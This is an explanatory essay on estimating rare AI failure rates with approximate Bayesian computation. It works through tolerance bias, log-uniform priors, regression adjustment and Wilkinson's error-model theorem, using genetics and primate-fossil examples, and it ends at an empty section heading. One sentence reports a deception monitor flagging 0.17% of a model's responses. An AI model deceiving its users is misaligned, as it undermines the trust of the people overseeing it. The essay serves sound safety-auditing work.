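# Estimating rare AI failure rates by simulation and rejection: how tolerance and summary statistics bias the answer

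## The problem, the vocabulary and the basic algorithm

Approximate Bayesian computation (ABC) is a family of statistical methods for estimating an unknown quantity when nobody can calculate how probable the observed data are. The analyst simulates data under many candidate values of the quantity and keeps the candidates whose simulated data resemble the real data. Geneticists developed the method in the 1990s to date common ancestors from DNA, and it has since spread to ecology, epidemiology and other fields where researchers can simulate data well but the formulas are hard to work with.

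Estimating the failure rates of deployed AI systems seems a natural next use for ABC. An outside auditor sees a sample of what a system did and often has no formula that connects the sample to the failure rate across all uses. But nobody appears to have published a study that applies ABC to this problem. The evidence on whether it would work therefore comes from ABC's record elsewhere, related research on language models, and worked examples with invented numbers.

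### Failure rates and the cost of counting

The *failure rate*, p, is the probability that one use of the system, drawn from its real pattern of use, ends in a defined failure. An auditor first has to settle what "one use" means (a single reply, say, or an agent run that lasts an hour) and what counts as failing. After that, the pattern of use matters a great deal. Write D(x) for the share of uses that start from prompt x, and r(x) for the chance that the system fails on that prompt. Then

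p = Σ D(x) · r(x), summed over all prompts x.

Suppose a coding assistant fails on 1 in 100 database migrations and on 1 in a million other tasks. If migrations make up 1% of its work, p is about 1 in 10,000. If a new customer raises that share to 10%, p rises to about 1 in 1,000, even though the model hasn't changed. A failure rate depends on how people use a system as well as on the system itself, so a rate measured on a benchmark may not hold in deployment.

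In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) distinguish the range of inputs people send from the range of outputs a model might give to any one input. Both affect p, and they interact. The researchers found that even a non-adversarial rewording of a query can change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude.

Small failure rates matter because models are used so many times. Angell and colleagues give the example of a model that receives a million queries a day and responds harmfully to each with probability 10⁻⁶, which means one harmful output a day on average. According to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), underestimates can miss real failure modes, while overestimates can raise false alarms or misdirect auditing effort.

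The obvious way to estimate p is to run the system n times and divide the number of failures by n. If the runs are independent, this estimate has a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)/n). The relative error is the standard deviation divided by p, which is about 1/√(np) for small p. Since np is the expected number of failures, precision depends on how many failures the runs produce, and a relative error of 10% requires about 100.

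| Failure rate | Runs for 50% relative error | Runs for 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 400 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 40,000 | 1 million |
| 1 in a million | 4 million | 100 million |

A hundred million one-minute agent runs take about 190 years of machine time, and a person or a program must label each one. When failures cluster on a few prompts or sessions, estimating the failure rate takes even more runs, because ten failures from one session carry much less information than ten from separate sessions.

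Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) point out in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* that frontier safety evaluations mostly count failures by brute force. That is sometimes enough. They cite OpenAI's system card for its o1 model, which reports that a deception monitor flagged 0.17% of responses to 100,000 synthetic prompts. That is about 170 flags, enough to estimate the flag rate on synthetic prompts with a relative error of roughly 8%.

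Counting failures works less well when the count is zero. Reichherzer and colleagues fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to write code that compares secret tokens without leaking information through its running time. A batch of 2,000 runs typically showed no failures. By the usual rule, zero failures in n independent runs give a 95% upper limit of about 3/n on the failure rate, here about 1 in 670, and no lower limit above zero. It took a few hundred thousand runs to determine by counting whether the fine-tuning had made failures rarer.

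### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Approximate Bayesian computation (ABC) is a way of doing Bayesian inference. In an invented example, an auditor thinks a customer-service agent fails either 1 time in 1,000 or 1 time in 100, and finds the two rates equally plausible. This starting distribution, with probability one half on each rate, is the *prior*. The auditor then watches 200 independent runs and sees no failures.

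The *likelihood* is the probability of the observed data, viewed as a function of the unknown quantity. The probability of 200 clean runs is 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 0.82, at the lower rate and 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 0.13, at the higher rate. Multiplying each likelihood by its prior probability and rescaling the results to sum to one gives probabilities of 86% for the lower rate and 14% for the higher rate. This updated distribution is the *posterior*. When the candidates form a continuous range, analysts usually report a *credible interval*, a range that contains the unknown value with a stated posterior probability.

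If the two candidate failure rates are instead 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000, again at even odds, and the auditor sees 2,000 clean runs, the likelihoods are 0.82 and 0.98. The posterior is then 46% to 54%, still close to even despite ten times as many runs as before. Dax, Heimel and Louppe (2026) stress in *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* that every Bayesian result holds only for the chosen prior, and with very rare failures the prior may supply most of the answer. ABC has the same problem, because simulating more data adds no failures to the real data.

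### When nobody can write the likelihood down

In these examples the likelihood could be written in one line because the runs were independent and shared one failure rate, so an auditor would not need ABC. But a real audit yields more than a count. Its *behaviour profile* is everything the auditor records about the sampled behaviour: which runs failed, on which prompts and in what way. Several things can make the probability of that profile infeasible to compute.

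The length of agent runs makes the probability of failure hard to calculate directly. Deistler, Boelts and colleagues (2025), in *Simulation-Based Inference*, illustrate the problem with the example of a thrown ball. An analyst observes the distance the ball travels and wants to infer the throwing angle, but a random tailwind also affects the flight. To get the likelihood of a distance, the analyst has to average over every possible wind. This is manageable with one hidden variable, but not feasible with the thousands that many realistic simulators contain. An agent run has a hidden variable at every step, because the model picks each token at random and each tool or web page returns something the auditor did not control. The probability of failure is the sum of the probabilities of all transcripts that would count as failing, and there are far too many to list.

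Runs may also share state. If agents work in the same code repository, a file that one of them corrupts can cause errors in the next five runs, so the auditor can no longer multiply the probabilities of separate runs.

Selection is another problem. Suppose a company hands over 500 logs and nobody recorded how it picked them. If some came from user complaints, failures are overrepresented, and a correct likelihood has to include each log's chance of being picked, which nobody knows.

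Finally, prompts differ in ways the auditor cannot see. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) deals with prompts that each have their own latent failure probability, where a few repetitions per prompt can miss failures. Statisticians call these probabilities *nuisance parameters* because the auditor does not want to know them individually, but they affect the data and a Bayesian likelihood has to average over them. That average has a simple formula if the model of how failure rates vary between prompts is simple enough, but usually not once the model includes carry-over between runs and an unknown selection rule.

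The likelihood still exists in all these cases, because any program that generates random data has one, whether or not anyone can evaluate it. For this reason, *Overview of Approximate Bayesian Computation* (Sisson, Fan and Beaumont, 2018) calls the common label "likelihood-free" a misnomer. *AABC* (Buzbas and Rosenberg, 2018) sorts problems into three groups. In the first, the likelihood has a full formula. In the second, the analyst can evaluate it up to a constant, which is enough for standard sampling methods. ABC is for the third, where the analyst cannot evaluate the likelihood but has the computing power to simulate data from the model many times.

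For an AI audit, someone has to write a *simulator*, a program that produces an artificial audit for any chosen parameter settings. The parameters might include the average failure rate, how unevenly failures fall across prompts, how much one failure raises the chance of the next, and how the logs were selected. Writing such a program is much easier than deriving the probability of its output. But if no parameter setting makes the simulator match reality, it is *misspecified*, and Deistler and colleagues warn of severe effects on the results.

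### The rejection algorithm

The simplest version of ABC is the rejection algorithm:

1. Draw a candidate value of the unknown parameters from the prior.
2. Run the simulator with that value to get an artificial data set of the same size as the real one.
3. Reduce the artificial data and the real data to the same *summary statistics*, a number or short list of numbers that stands in for the full data.
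4. Measure the distance between the two summaries. Keep the candidate if the distance is no larger than a chosen *tolerance*, ε, and discard it otherwise.
5. Repeat until enough candidates have survived. The survivors are an approximate sample from the posterior.

For the customer-service agent, the computer draws 10,000 candidate rates, about 5,000 at 1 in 1,000 and 5,000 at 1 in 100, and simulates 200 runs for each draw. The auditor keeps a draw only if its simulated audit has zero failures, as the real audit did. About 4,090 of the draws at 1 in 1,000 survive, and about 670 of the draws at 1 in 100. The surviving draws are split 86% to 14%, which is the same posterior as before, but the auditor got it without computing 0.999²⁰⁰.

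For any fixed candidate, the likelihood is by definition the probability that a simulated data set equals the real one. The algorithm draws candidates from the prior and accepts each with probability equal to its likelihood, so the accepted candidates follow the posterior distribution.

*Approximate Bayesian Computational methods* (2011) traces this algorithm to a 1984 paper by the statistician Donald Rubin, who offered it as an intuitive way to understand posterior distributions, not as a method for cases where the likelihood is missing. Geneticists faced such cases. In *Inferring coalescence times from DNA sequence data* (1997), Tavaré, Balding and colleagues wanted to estimate how long ago a sample of DNA sequences from one species last shared an ancestor, but explicit formulas tended to be "either unavailable or unilluminating". Their rejection algorithm replaced the full sequences with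 one number, the count of sites at which the sequences differ.

Pritchard, Seielstad and colleagues (1999) took this further in *Population Growth of Human Y Chromosomes*, using data on eight repetitive stretches of DNA from 445 men. They drew five parameters from priors, including the mutation rate and the speed of population growth, and simulated family trees and mutations for each draw. They then compared three summaries of the simulated data with those of the real data: the average variance in repeat numbers, the average chance that two random chromosomes differ at a given stretch, and the number of distinct chromosome types. They kept a draw if each simulated summary was within a set fraction (0.1 or less) of the real value.

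They ran at least a million simulations per analysis. They accepted roughly 1 in 1,000 under the model with population growth, but for some populations fewer than 1 in a million under a model of constant size. They estimated that the common ancestor of the worldwide sample lived about 46,000 years ago, with a 95% interval from 16,000 to 126,000 years. The prior range was 8,000 to more than 9 million years, so the data narrowed it far more than an auditor with no recorded failures should expect.

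Buzbas and Rosenberg set out the two approximations that separate this procedure from the exact one. Summaries replace the data, because a large simulated data set almost never reproduces a real one in every detail. And "close" replaces "equal", because even the summaries may almost never match exactly. In symbols, with π for the prior, θ for the parameters, s for the simulated summary and s_obs for the real one, the algorithm samples from

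π_ε(θ | s_obs) ∝ π(θ) · Pr(distance between s and s_obs ≤ ε | θ).

At zero tolerance (ε = 0), the algorithm returns the posterior given the summary. This equals the posterior given all the data only if the summary is *sufficient*, meaning that it loses no information about the parameters. The number of failures is sufficient when runs are independent and share one rate. It is generally not sufficient when failures are clustered, and reducing ε does not recover the lost information.

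At a very large tolerance, the algorithm accepts every draw and returns the prior. In the customer-service example, a tolerance of 200 failures returns the original 50% to 50%, and a tolerance of just one failure already lowers 86% to 71%. This is a particular problem for rare failures, because a result close to the prior could mean either that the data contained little information or that ε was too large. The natural check is to rerun the analysis with a smaller ε. Pritchard and colleagues did this and found that smaller tolerances typically did not narrow their intervals much.

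A tighter tolerance takes more computing time. Sisson and colleagues illustrate this by estimating the density of tiny impurities in steel from the 112 visible in one slice. When they required a simulated count of exactly 112, they kept about 25,000 of 5 million draws, or 0.5%. Allowing a difference of 10 raised the acceptance rate to 10.5%, and allowing a difference of 20 raised it to 20.5% but made the posterior visibly too wide.

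### Three activities that all involve simulation

ABC is easy to confuse with two other ways of estimating an AI system's failure rate. Only the last row of this table is ABC.

| Activity | What the computer runs | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling and counting | The AI system, on test prompts | A share of failures on those prompts |
| Forward simulation of deployment | The AI system, in imitated conditions of use | A forecast share of failures in real use |
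| Simulating whole audits | A stand-in for the system and the audit, under many candidate failure rates | A posterior distribution for the failure rate |

OpenAI's recent work uses forward simulation. Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, take de-identified conversations with an earlier model, keep the opening of each one fixed, and have the unreleased candidate model write the next reply. OpenAI calls the result a "deployment-like preview" of the candidate in its announcement, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). The method simulates the deployment setting but runs the real candidate model. The analyst counts the model's failures without drawing a failure rate from a prior or rejecting any simulations.

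ABC cannot run on the AI system alone, because step 2 of the algorithm requires setting the failure rate. An auditor cannot set a deployed model's failure rate to 1 in 1,000 to see what an audit would then look like, so ABC needs the stand-in. Once the real audit is over, the auditor never has to run the AI system again and can simulate a million artificial audits on an ordinary computer.

"Black box" also causes some confusion, since it can refer to two things. In the simulation literature it describes the simulator, as when Deistler and colleagues use it for programs that an analyst can run forward without access to their inner workings. An AI audit uses the term for the AI system, based on how much of it the auditor can see.

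An auditor who has only a model's outputs can use all three methods. Counting needs nothing else. Forward simulation also needs realistic conversations, which used to give developers with private logs an advantage. Williams and colleagues report that public chat datasets can serve as the starting point instead and still give useful information about misbehaviour rates in production. ABC needs the behaviour profile from one audit and a simulator that the auditor wrote.

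Access to output probabilities makes sampling far more efficient. Reichherzer and colleagues use a model's full next-token probabilities before and after fine-tuning to create versions in which the failure is common, then estimate the rare rate from those versions. Access to the model's internals can make sampling more efficient still. Angell and colleagues add a vector to the internal activations so that harmful outputs become frequent, then reweight the sampled outputs to correct for the change, a technique called *importance sampling*. Both methods could in principle speed up the sampling inside a simulated deployment.

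Deeper access mostly reduces the need for ABC. An auditor who can read token probabilities can calculate part of the likelihood directly, which is better than simulating it. But the auditor can't learn from token probabilities how a company chose which logs to hand over, or what a shared repository looked like when a run began, and would still need a simulator for those parts of the audit.

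## Independent test runs: measuring the tolerance bias against an exact answer

ABC is hard to check on the problems people use it for, because nobody knows the right answer to them. It is easy to check on a problem that doesn't need it. Take an invented audit of n = 10,000 runs that pass or fail independently, all with the same failure rate p. The probability of exactly k failures is binomial:

Pr(k | p) = C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

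where C(n, k) counts the ways to choose which k runs fail. The exact posterior follows in a line or two. Given enough simulations, any gap between it and the ABC answer comes from the tolerance.

Real evaluations reach this size. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports 9,000 generations per model, but they came from only 90 prompts, so the runs probably lack the independence this example requires.

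Turner and Van Zandt (2012), in *A tutorial on approximate Bayesian computation*, ran the same kind of check with the tolerance at zero, so simulated and observed counts had to match exactly. They simulated listeners who detect a tone correctly 70% of the time, gave every success rate from 0 to 1 the same prior probability, and collected 10,000 accepted values per listener. The results almost matched the exact posteriors. So the algorithm works at zero tolerance, but this check doesn't show how a larger tolerance affects the answer.

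### What a tolerance lets in

The prior is the same uniform one. If a simulated audit has exactly j failures, the failure rate that produced it is a draw from the exact posterior for j failures, Beta(j+1, n−j+1), which has mean (j+1)/(n+2). ABC accepts every j within ε of the real count, so the accepted draws come from a mixture of these distributions. The weight on each distribution depends on how often the simulator produces that count.

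Under a uniform prior on p, every failure count from 0 to n is equally likely. Each run can be simulated by drawing a uniform random number between 0 and 1 and counting a failure if the number is below p. Since p is drawn from the same distribution, it is equally likely to have any rank among the n+1 numbers. The number of failures is how many of the other numbers lie below p, so each count has probability 1/(n+1). The accepted draws of p therefore follow an equal-weight mixture of Beta(j+1, n−j+1) over the counts j inside the tolerance.

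### No failures in 10,000 runs

Suppose the real audit found no failures. With ε = 0, the posterior mean is 1/(n+2), or about 1 in 10,000. The 95% upper bound is about 3 in 10,000, which agrees with the "rule of three", 3/n. The rule works because the chance of n clean runs, (1−p)ⁿ, drops to 5% when p is about 3/n (the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3). Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces the rule to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and applies it to safety tests of language models. By Kaur's figures, a model that fails 1 time in 10,000 has a 36.8% chance of passing 10,000 runs without a failure.

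With a positive tolerance, ABC also accepts simulated audits with 1, 2 and up to ε failures. The posterior mean becomes the average of (j+1)/(n+2) over j = 0 to ε, which is

(1 + ε/2) / (n + 2).

| Tolerance (failures) | Posterior mean, per 10,000 runs | 95% upper bound, per 10,000 runs | Simulated audits per accepted draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 10,001 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 4.1 | 5,001 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 5.2 | 3,334 |
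| 5 | 3.5 | 8.3 | 1,667 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 13.3 | 909 |

Even a tolerance of five failures in 10,000 runs multiplies the estimated failure rate by 3.5 and the upper bound by almost 2.8.

A larger audit doesn't help if the tolerance stays at five failures, because both factors are nearly the same for any large n. In *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026), language models translated plain descriptions into an engineering language in 604 test cases, and none ended in failure. The exact calculation puts the failure rate below about 0.5% with 95% confidence, while ABC with a tolerance of five would have put it below about 1.4%.

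This bias at least errs on the cautious side, since it is upward for any prior. This is because every extra simulated audit that the tolerance lets in has more failures than the real one, and more failures always mean a higher posterior mean.

### What the tolerance saves

Researchers usually use a positive tolerance to save computing time. With no failures observed, the acceptance probability is (ε+1)/(n+1), so acceptance is six times as likely with a tolerance of five as with a tolerance of zero. With a stand-in simulator the saving hardly matters, because each artificial audit needs only one binomial random number.

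The number of runs would matter if the auditor wanted realism and used a real model for every simulated run. The auditor would then need a way to set the failure rate, perhaps by sending a chosen share of calls to a deliberately broken version. At zero tolerance, one accepted draw would take an average of 10,001 audits of 10,000 runs each, or about 100 million runs, and a usable posterior needs perhaps a thousand accepted draws. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, call plain sampling computationally infeasible at about 10 million model calls, a tenth of what one accepted draw would take. Their figure is for estimating a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with 10% relative error.

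A tolerance of five reduces the 100 million runs per accepted draw to about 17 million, but stopping simulated audits early saves far more. At zero tolerance, the auditor can abandon a simulated audit at its first failure, since it can no longer match the real one. Under the uniform prior this happens after about ten runs on average, because most of the proposed failure rates are far too high. Each accepted draw then takes about 98,000 runs. At a tolerance of five, the auditor has to wait for the sixth failure, and each accepted draw takes about 83,000. With early stopping, the tolerance therefore saves only 15% of the runs, and it makes the estimate 3.5 times too high.

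Most of the remaining waste comes from the prior. *A Comparison of Kernels for ABC-SMC* (2025) notes that rejection ABC spends most of its time simulating under parameter values with little posterior support. Here, a uniform prior puts 99% of its probability on failure rates above 1%, and at those rates 10,000 clean runs essentially never happen.

### Two failures and a different prior

An auditor who doesn't know even the order of magnitude of a failure rate p may prefer a prior that is uniform in log p. This prior gives the range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 the same probability as the range from 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000. It needs a lowest allowed rate, so here p ranges from 10⁻⁸ to 1. Suppose the real audit found two failures and the auditor sets the tolerance ε to 2, so that the method accepts simulated audits with zero to four failures.

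The counts are no longer equally common. Averaging the binomial formula over this prior gives j failures a relative weight of 1/j when j is at least 1, so the weights for one to four failures are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. The weight for zero failures is much larger, about 8.6, because half of the prior's probability lies on failure rates below 1 in 10,000, where most audits of this size find no failures.

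As a result, about 81% of the accepted draws come from simulated audits with no failures, even though the real audit had two. The posterior mean falls from the exact answer of 2/n, or 1 in 5,000, to about 0.47/n, or 1 in 21,000. The median drops much further, from about 1 in 6,000 to about 1 in 470,000.

I think auditors should treat the two errors very differently for safety. The inflated estimate after a clean audit leads to extra caution, while this error makes a system with known failures look four times as reliable as it is.

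The tolerance also makes the low end of the prior matter when it shouldn't. Two recorded failures rule out a rate of one in a billion, so the exact posterior barely changes when the auditor moves the lowest allowed rate. The ABC posterior does change, because the tolerance accepts simulated audits with no failures.

| Lowest rate the prior allows | Accepted draws from clean audits | ABC mean, per 10,000 runs | Exact mean, per 10,000 runs |
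|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 66% | 0.82 | 2.0 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 81% | 0.47 | 2.0 |
| 10⁻¹² | 90% | 0.25 | 2.0 |

With the uniform prior, the same two failures and the same tolerance, the mean is still 3/(n+2). The counts 0 to 4 get equal weight and lie evenly around 2, so the errors in the mean cancel, but the standard deviation is about 29% too large. A prior that gave more weight to high failure rates would push the mean up. In general, the tolerance pulls the estimate towards whichever nearby counts the prior makes most common. The exception is an audit with no failures, where the tolerance can only pull the estimate up because no count is below zero.

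### The general theory, and where it stops applying

Statisticians have worked out how this kind of error behaves in better-behaved problems. Barber, Voss and Webster (2018), in *The Rate of Convergence for Approximate Bayesian Computation*, study the basic rejection algorithm with sufficient summaries. As ε shrinks towards zero, they prove that

- the bias of an ABC estimate is proportional to ε²;
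- the cost of N accepted draws is proportional to N · ε⁻ᑫ, where q is the number of summary statistics;
- with the best choice of ε, the error shrinks in proportion to cost^(−2/(q+4)).

Ordinary Monte Carlo sampling has no tolerance and so no such bias, and its error is proportional to the inverse square root of the amount of computing. To cut the error to a tenth, it needs 100 times as much computing. ABC needs about 316 times as much with one summary statistic, about 3,200 times with three, and 10 million times with ten. Barber and colleagues warn against relying too heavily on comparisons between different numbers of summaries, because the constants that multiply these error rates also change with the problem.

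The exponent comes from balancing bias against noise. A smaller ε reduces the bias but leaves fewer accepted draws, which makes the average noisier. Both errors shrink at the same rate if ε falls in proportion to N^(−1/4), so an auditor who collects 16 times as many accepted draws should halve the tolerance. The researchers tested this on a toy problem with two normally distributed observations and a known answer. The measured error fell at very nearly the predicted rate. The bias followed the ε² curve at small tolerances but departed from it at large ones, as the accepted draws came to resemble the prior.

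The ε² scaling of the bias depends on ABC accepting simulated summaries symmetrically around the observed one. Near the observed summary, a smooth function is roughly a straight line plus a little curvature. When ABC averages over everything within ε, the linear errors from summaries above the observed one cancel those from summaries below, and the curvature leaves an error of order ε².

The theorem's prediction holds approximately for audits with many failures. With 100 observed failures and the log-uniform prior, a tolerance of 10 makes the mean about 0.4% too low, which is negligible. Doubling the tolerance to 20 makes it about 1.4% too low, close to the predicted fourfold increase.

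When no failures are observed, the symmetric window has no lower half. A simulated audit with 3 failures can't be offset by one with −3, so the bias is ε/(2(n+2)), and halving the tolerance only halves it. The theorem doesn't apply here because it requires the summary to have a smooth probability density around the observed value, and a count has no density. A smooth curve approximates counts in the hundreds well, but not counts between zero and five. An auditor also can't shrink ε gradually towards zero, because the smallest step is one failure.

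Other general results have the same gap. Frazier, Martin and colleagues (2016), in *Asymptotic Properties of Approximate Bayesian Computation*, work out how fast the tolerance must shrink, as data accumulate, for ABC to give valid credible intervals. They assume that the true parameter lies away from the edge of its range and that the summaries are approximately normally distributed. A system with any fixed failure rate above zero meets these conditions once it has failed often enough, but an audit that expects about one failure will have far too few.

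### Matching the failure count exactly

The simplest remedy is to set the tolerance on the failure count to zero and allow a tolerance only on any other summaries. For the binomial audit, this removes the bias completely. It also takes little compute with a sensible prior. Under the log-uniform prior, for example, about 47% of simulated audits have no failures and about 2.7% have exactly two.

The uniform prior requires more simulations. An auditor who simulates 10,000 audits and accepts only those with zero failures has a 37% chance of accepting none. *On the minimax-rate optimality of approximate Bayesian computation in nonparametric problems* (2026) defines rejection ABC with a fallback distribution for this case, but the fallback contains no information from the audit.

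Exact matching has two limits even in this simple setting. It assumes every pass or fail label is correct, whereas a nonzero tolerance can sometimes account for labelling errors. It also doesn't reduce the prior's influence. After 10,000 runs with no failures, the exact posterior mean is 1 in 10,000 under the uniform prior and about 1 in 86,000 under the log-uniform one.

An auditor who has already run ABC with a wide tolerance doesn't have to rerun it to try smaller ones. Vihola and Franks (2019), in *On the Use of Approximate Bayesian Computation Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, recommend storing the distance for each accepted draw and recalculating the estimate for every smaller tolerance. They developed this for a version of ABC that moves step by step from one accepted draw to the next, but it works just as well with plain rejection. In the clean audit, the mean would fall steadily from 3.5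 to 3.0, 2.5, 2.0, 1.5 and finally 1.0 per 10,000 as ε goes from five to zero, which is a clear sign of tolerance bias.

### Choosing a better distance

A tolerance expressed as a difference between two proportions can bias the estimate more than its size suggests. Turner and Van Zandt measured distance this way, which was harmless at zero tolerance. But in an audit of 10,000 runs with no failures, a tolerance of one percentage point accepts simulations with up to 100 failures, and the posterior mean is 51 times the exact value.

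Many applied studies set the tolerance indirectly by keeping a fixed share of the closest simulations. *Variable opportunities for outcrossing result in hotspots of novel genetic variation*, a study of a plant pathogen, kept the closest 500 of 100,000 (0.5%). That share may have suited its data. In the clean audit with a uniform prior, however, the closest 0.5% of simulations would include all those with up to about 49 failures and give a mean failure rate of about 1 in 390, instead of 1 in 10,000.

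A relative distance, like the one Pritchard and colleagues used, avoids both problems. A 10% rule allows a difference of 10 when the observed count is 100, where the bias is tiny, and requires an exact match when the observed count is 2. The relative distance is undefined when the observed count is zero, because it divides by that count. In that case, it is better to require an exact match than to add a small constant to every count, because the constant would determine how many failures are treated as close to none.

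### Regression adjustment

The most widely used correction accepts draws from a wide window and then repairs them. Blum (2009), in *Approximate Bayesian Computation*, sets out the method, which Beaumont, Zhang and Balding introduced in 2002. The analyst fits a straight line that predicts the parameter from the summary among the accepted draws, then slides each draw along that line to where it would have been if its summary had matched the real one. For a failure count, with b as the slope of the line,

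adjusted p = p − b · (simulated count − real count).

In theory, the gain from regression adjustment is large. Li and Fearnhead (2016), in *Convergence of Regression-Adjusted Approximate Bayesian Computation*, show that with a suitable tolerance the adjusted posterior gives correct uncertainty as data accumulate, even as the acceptance probability approaches one, whereas plain ABC gives correct uncertainty only if the acceptance probability goes to zero.

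For the clean audit with ε = 5, the adjustment corrects the mean but not the spread. The posterior mean (j+1)/(n+2) is exactly linear in j, the number of simulated failures, so subtracting 1/(n+2) for each failure returns the mean to exactly 1 in 10,000. But draws from audits with five failures vary much more than draws from clean ones, and shifting them down doesn't reduce that variation. The 95% upper bound falls from 8.3 to about 4.5 per 10,000, still 50% above the correct 3.0, and about 28% of the adjusted failure rates are negative.

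*Estimating demographic parameters from large-scale population genomic data using Approximate Bayesian Computation* warns of "nonsense values" outside the prior range and recommends transforming the parameters first. Thornton (2009), in *Automating approximate Bayesian computation by local linear regression*, provides two such transformations in a software package. For a positive quantity, the usual choice is to adjust its logarithm and then convert back, which rules out negative rates. In the clean audit, however, the average of log p is a curved function of the failure count, steepest between zero and one, which a straight line does not capture. The adjusted mean is nearly right at about 1.05 per 10,000, but the upper bound falls to about 2.4, below the correct 3.0, so the auditor would claim more safety than 10,000 clean runs can support.

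The error is harder to see in the example with two failures and the log-uniform prior. Adjusting p itself raises the mean from 0.47 to about 2.02 per 10,000, which is almost exactly right. But most of the accepted draws came from clean audits and had failure rates close to zero, so the adjustment moves them all to nearly the same value. Close to two thirds of the adjusted draws fall between 1.9 and 2.0 per 10,000, where the exact posterior has less than 3% of its probability. An auditor who checked only the mean would accept the result and believe that two failures had determined the rate to within a few percent.

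Blum's analysis explains these failures. The adjustment works best when the average parameter value is a linear function of the summary and the spread around that average is constant. Under those conditions, the analyst can use any tolerance, however large. Otherwise, Blum finds that the adjusted estimate can be better or worse than the plain one. The spread is never constant for rare failures, because uncertainty about the rate grows with the number of failures seen. Adjustment is therefore more useful for summaries that an auditor can't match exactly, such as the average length of failed runs, but it still relies on a simulator that resembles the real system.

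## Primate fossils and imperfect graders: reading the tolerance as an error model

A tolerance biases the answer, but it can also be read as an assumption about the data. In *Approximate Bayesian computation (ABC) gives exact results*, Wilkinson (2013) proved that ABC with a tolerance gives the exact answer to a slightly different problem, in which the data contain random errors with a particular distribution. An auditor can compare those errors with the mistakes in a real failure log and substitute more realistic ones. One of Wilkinson's examples is estimating the age of the primates, where what happened is easy to separate from what people later found.

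### Dating the first primates

No known primate fossil is more than 54.8 million years old, but the last common ancestor of living primates must have lived earlier. In *Estimating primate divergence times by using conditioned birth-and-death processes*, Wilkinson and Tavaré (2009) tried to estimate how much earlier. Biologists disagree about whether primates already existed when the dinosaurs died out, about 65 million years ago. The fossil data are 14 species counts, one per geological epoch, including 119 from the Middle Eocene, 3 from the Late Oligocene and none from before the Eocene. Biologists also know of 376 living species.

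The model starts with two species at an unknown date and generates a family tree that nobody can observe. Each species lasts for a random time and then either dies out or splits into two. This *branching process* determines N_i, the number of species that lived at some point during epoch i. In the simplest version, each species has the same probability α of leaving a fossil that someone later finds. The number of fossil species, D_i, then follows Binomial(N_i, α).

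With θ for the starting date and the speed of branching, the likelihood is

Pr(D | θ, α) = Σ Pr(D | N, α) · Pr(N | θ), summed over all possible species numbers N.

The first factor is a product of binomial probabilities, but the second has no usable formula. In 1948 the mathematician David Kendall worked out how many species such a process has alive at any one moment. But N_i counts every species that lived during an epoch, and Wilkinson and Tavaré cite Kendall's work as showing that this cumulative count is intractable.

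But a tree is easy to simulate, so Plagnol and Tavaré used ABC in *Approximate Bayesian Computation and MCMC* (2004), comparing the simulated and real numbers of fossil species in each epoch. Wilkinson and Tavaré later did the same with a more detailed model. They got 2,185 accepted draws from about three weeks of computing time, and estimated a 46% probability that the common ancestor lived before the dinosaurs died out.

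Wilkinson, Steiper and colleagues (2011), in *Dating Primate Divergences through an Integrated Analysis of Palaeontological and Molecular Data*, treated more of the parameters as unknown. Their probability was 70% with the binomial model of fossil finds, and 30% with a different model of finds and a mass extinction 65 million years ago. Nobody can check either figure against a known answer. Genetic evidence doesn't settle the question either, because *Macroevolutionary Dynamics and Historical Biogeography of Primate Diversification*, a study of 367 primate species, dates the ancestor to between 63 and 71 million years ago, a range that spans the boundary.

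The tolerance in the 2011 analysis was generous. The distance was the sum of three mismatches: in the share of fossil species from each epoch, the total number of fossil species and the number of living species. A simulated record could have twice as many fossil species as the real one and still pass if the other two quantities matched perfectly. Wilkinson and colleagues welcomed the wider posterior, because their model was rough and extra uncertainty seemed conservative. But an auditor can't rely on a tolerance being conservative. Whether it is depends on the errors it implies, and with two recorded failures it can make the estimate much lower than the exact answer.

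### Wilkinson's theorem

Suppose the real data D equal the simulator's output X at the true parameters plus an independent random error e:

D = X + e.

Let g be the probability distribution of e. The algorithm runs as before, except that it keeps each draw with probability g(D − X)/c instead of checking whether X is within ε of D. Here c is the largest value of g, so this probability never exceeds one.

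The theorem states that the accepted draws are an exact sample from the posterior for a world in which D = X + e. The proof for count data takes two lines. A candidate θ survives with probability

Σ Pr(x | θ) · g(D − x) / c, summed over all outputs x.

The likelihood of θ in that world is the probability that the simulator produces some x and the error makes up the difference:

Σ Pr(x | θ) · g(D − x), summed over all outputs x.

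The two differ only by the constant c, so the accepted draws follow the posterior.

Ordinary ABC is the same algorithm with a flat g, so using a hard cut-off means assuming that every error up to ε is equally likely and larger errors never happen. In Wilkinson's words, ABC gives "exact inference, but for the wrong model". If the analyst compares summaries instead of full data, the error applies to the summaries, and the theorem doesn't recover any information they lost.

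Wilkinson applies this to the Y-chromosome study by Pritchard and colleagues, who counted 316 distinct chromosome types and accepted simulations within 10% of that count. This is equivalent to assuming that the true count was equally likely to be anywhere from 284 to 348 and could not be 349, which seems an unlikely pattern for laboratory error.

The theorem also explains why Beaumont, Zhang and Balding found ABC more accurate on these data when the acceptance probability fell smoothly with distance than when it dropped to zero at a cut-off. Wilkinson points out that they used the same ε for both rules. At equal ε, their smooth rule implies an error with only 60% of the variance that the cut-off implies, so it should come closer to the error-free posterior.

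### What a tolerance of five failures assumes

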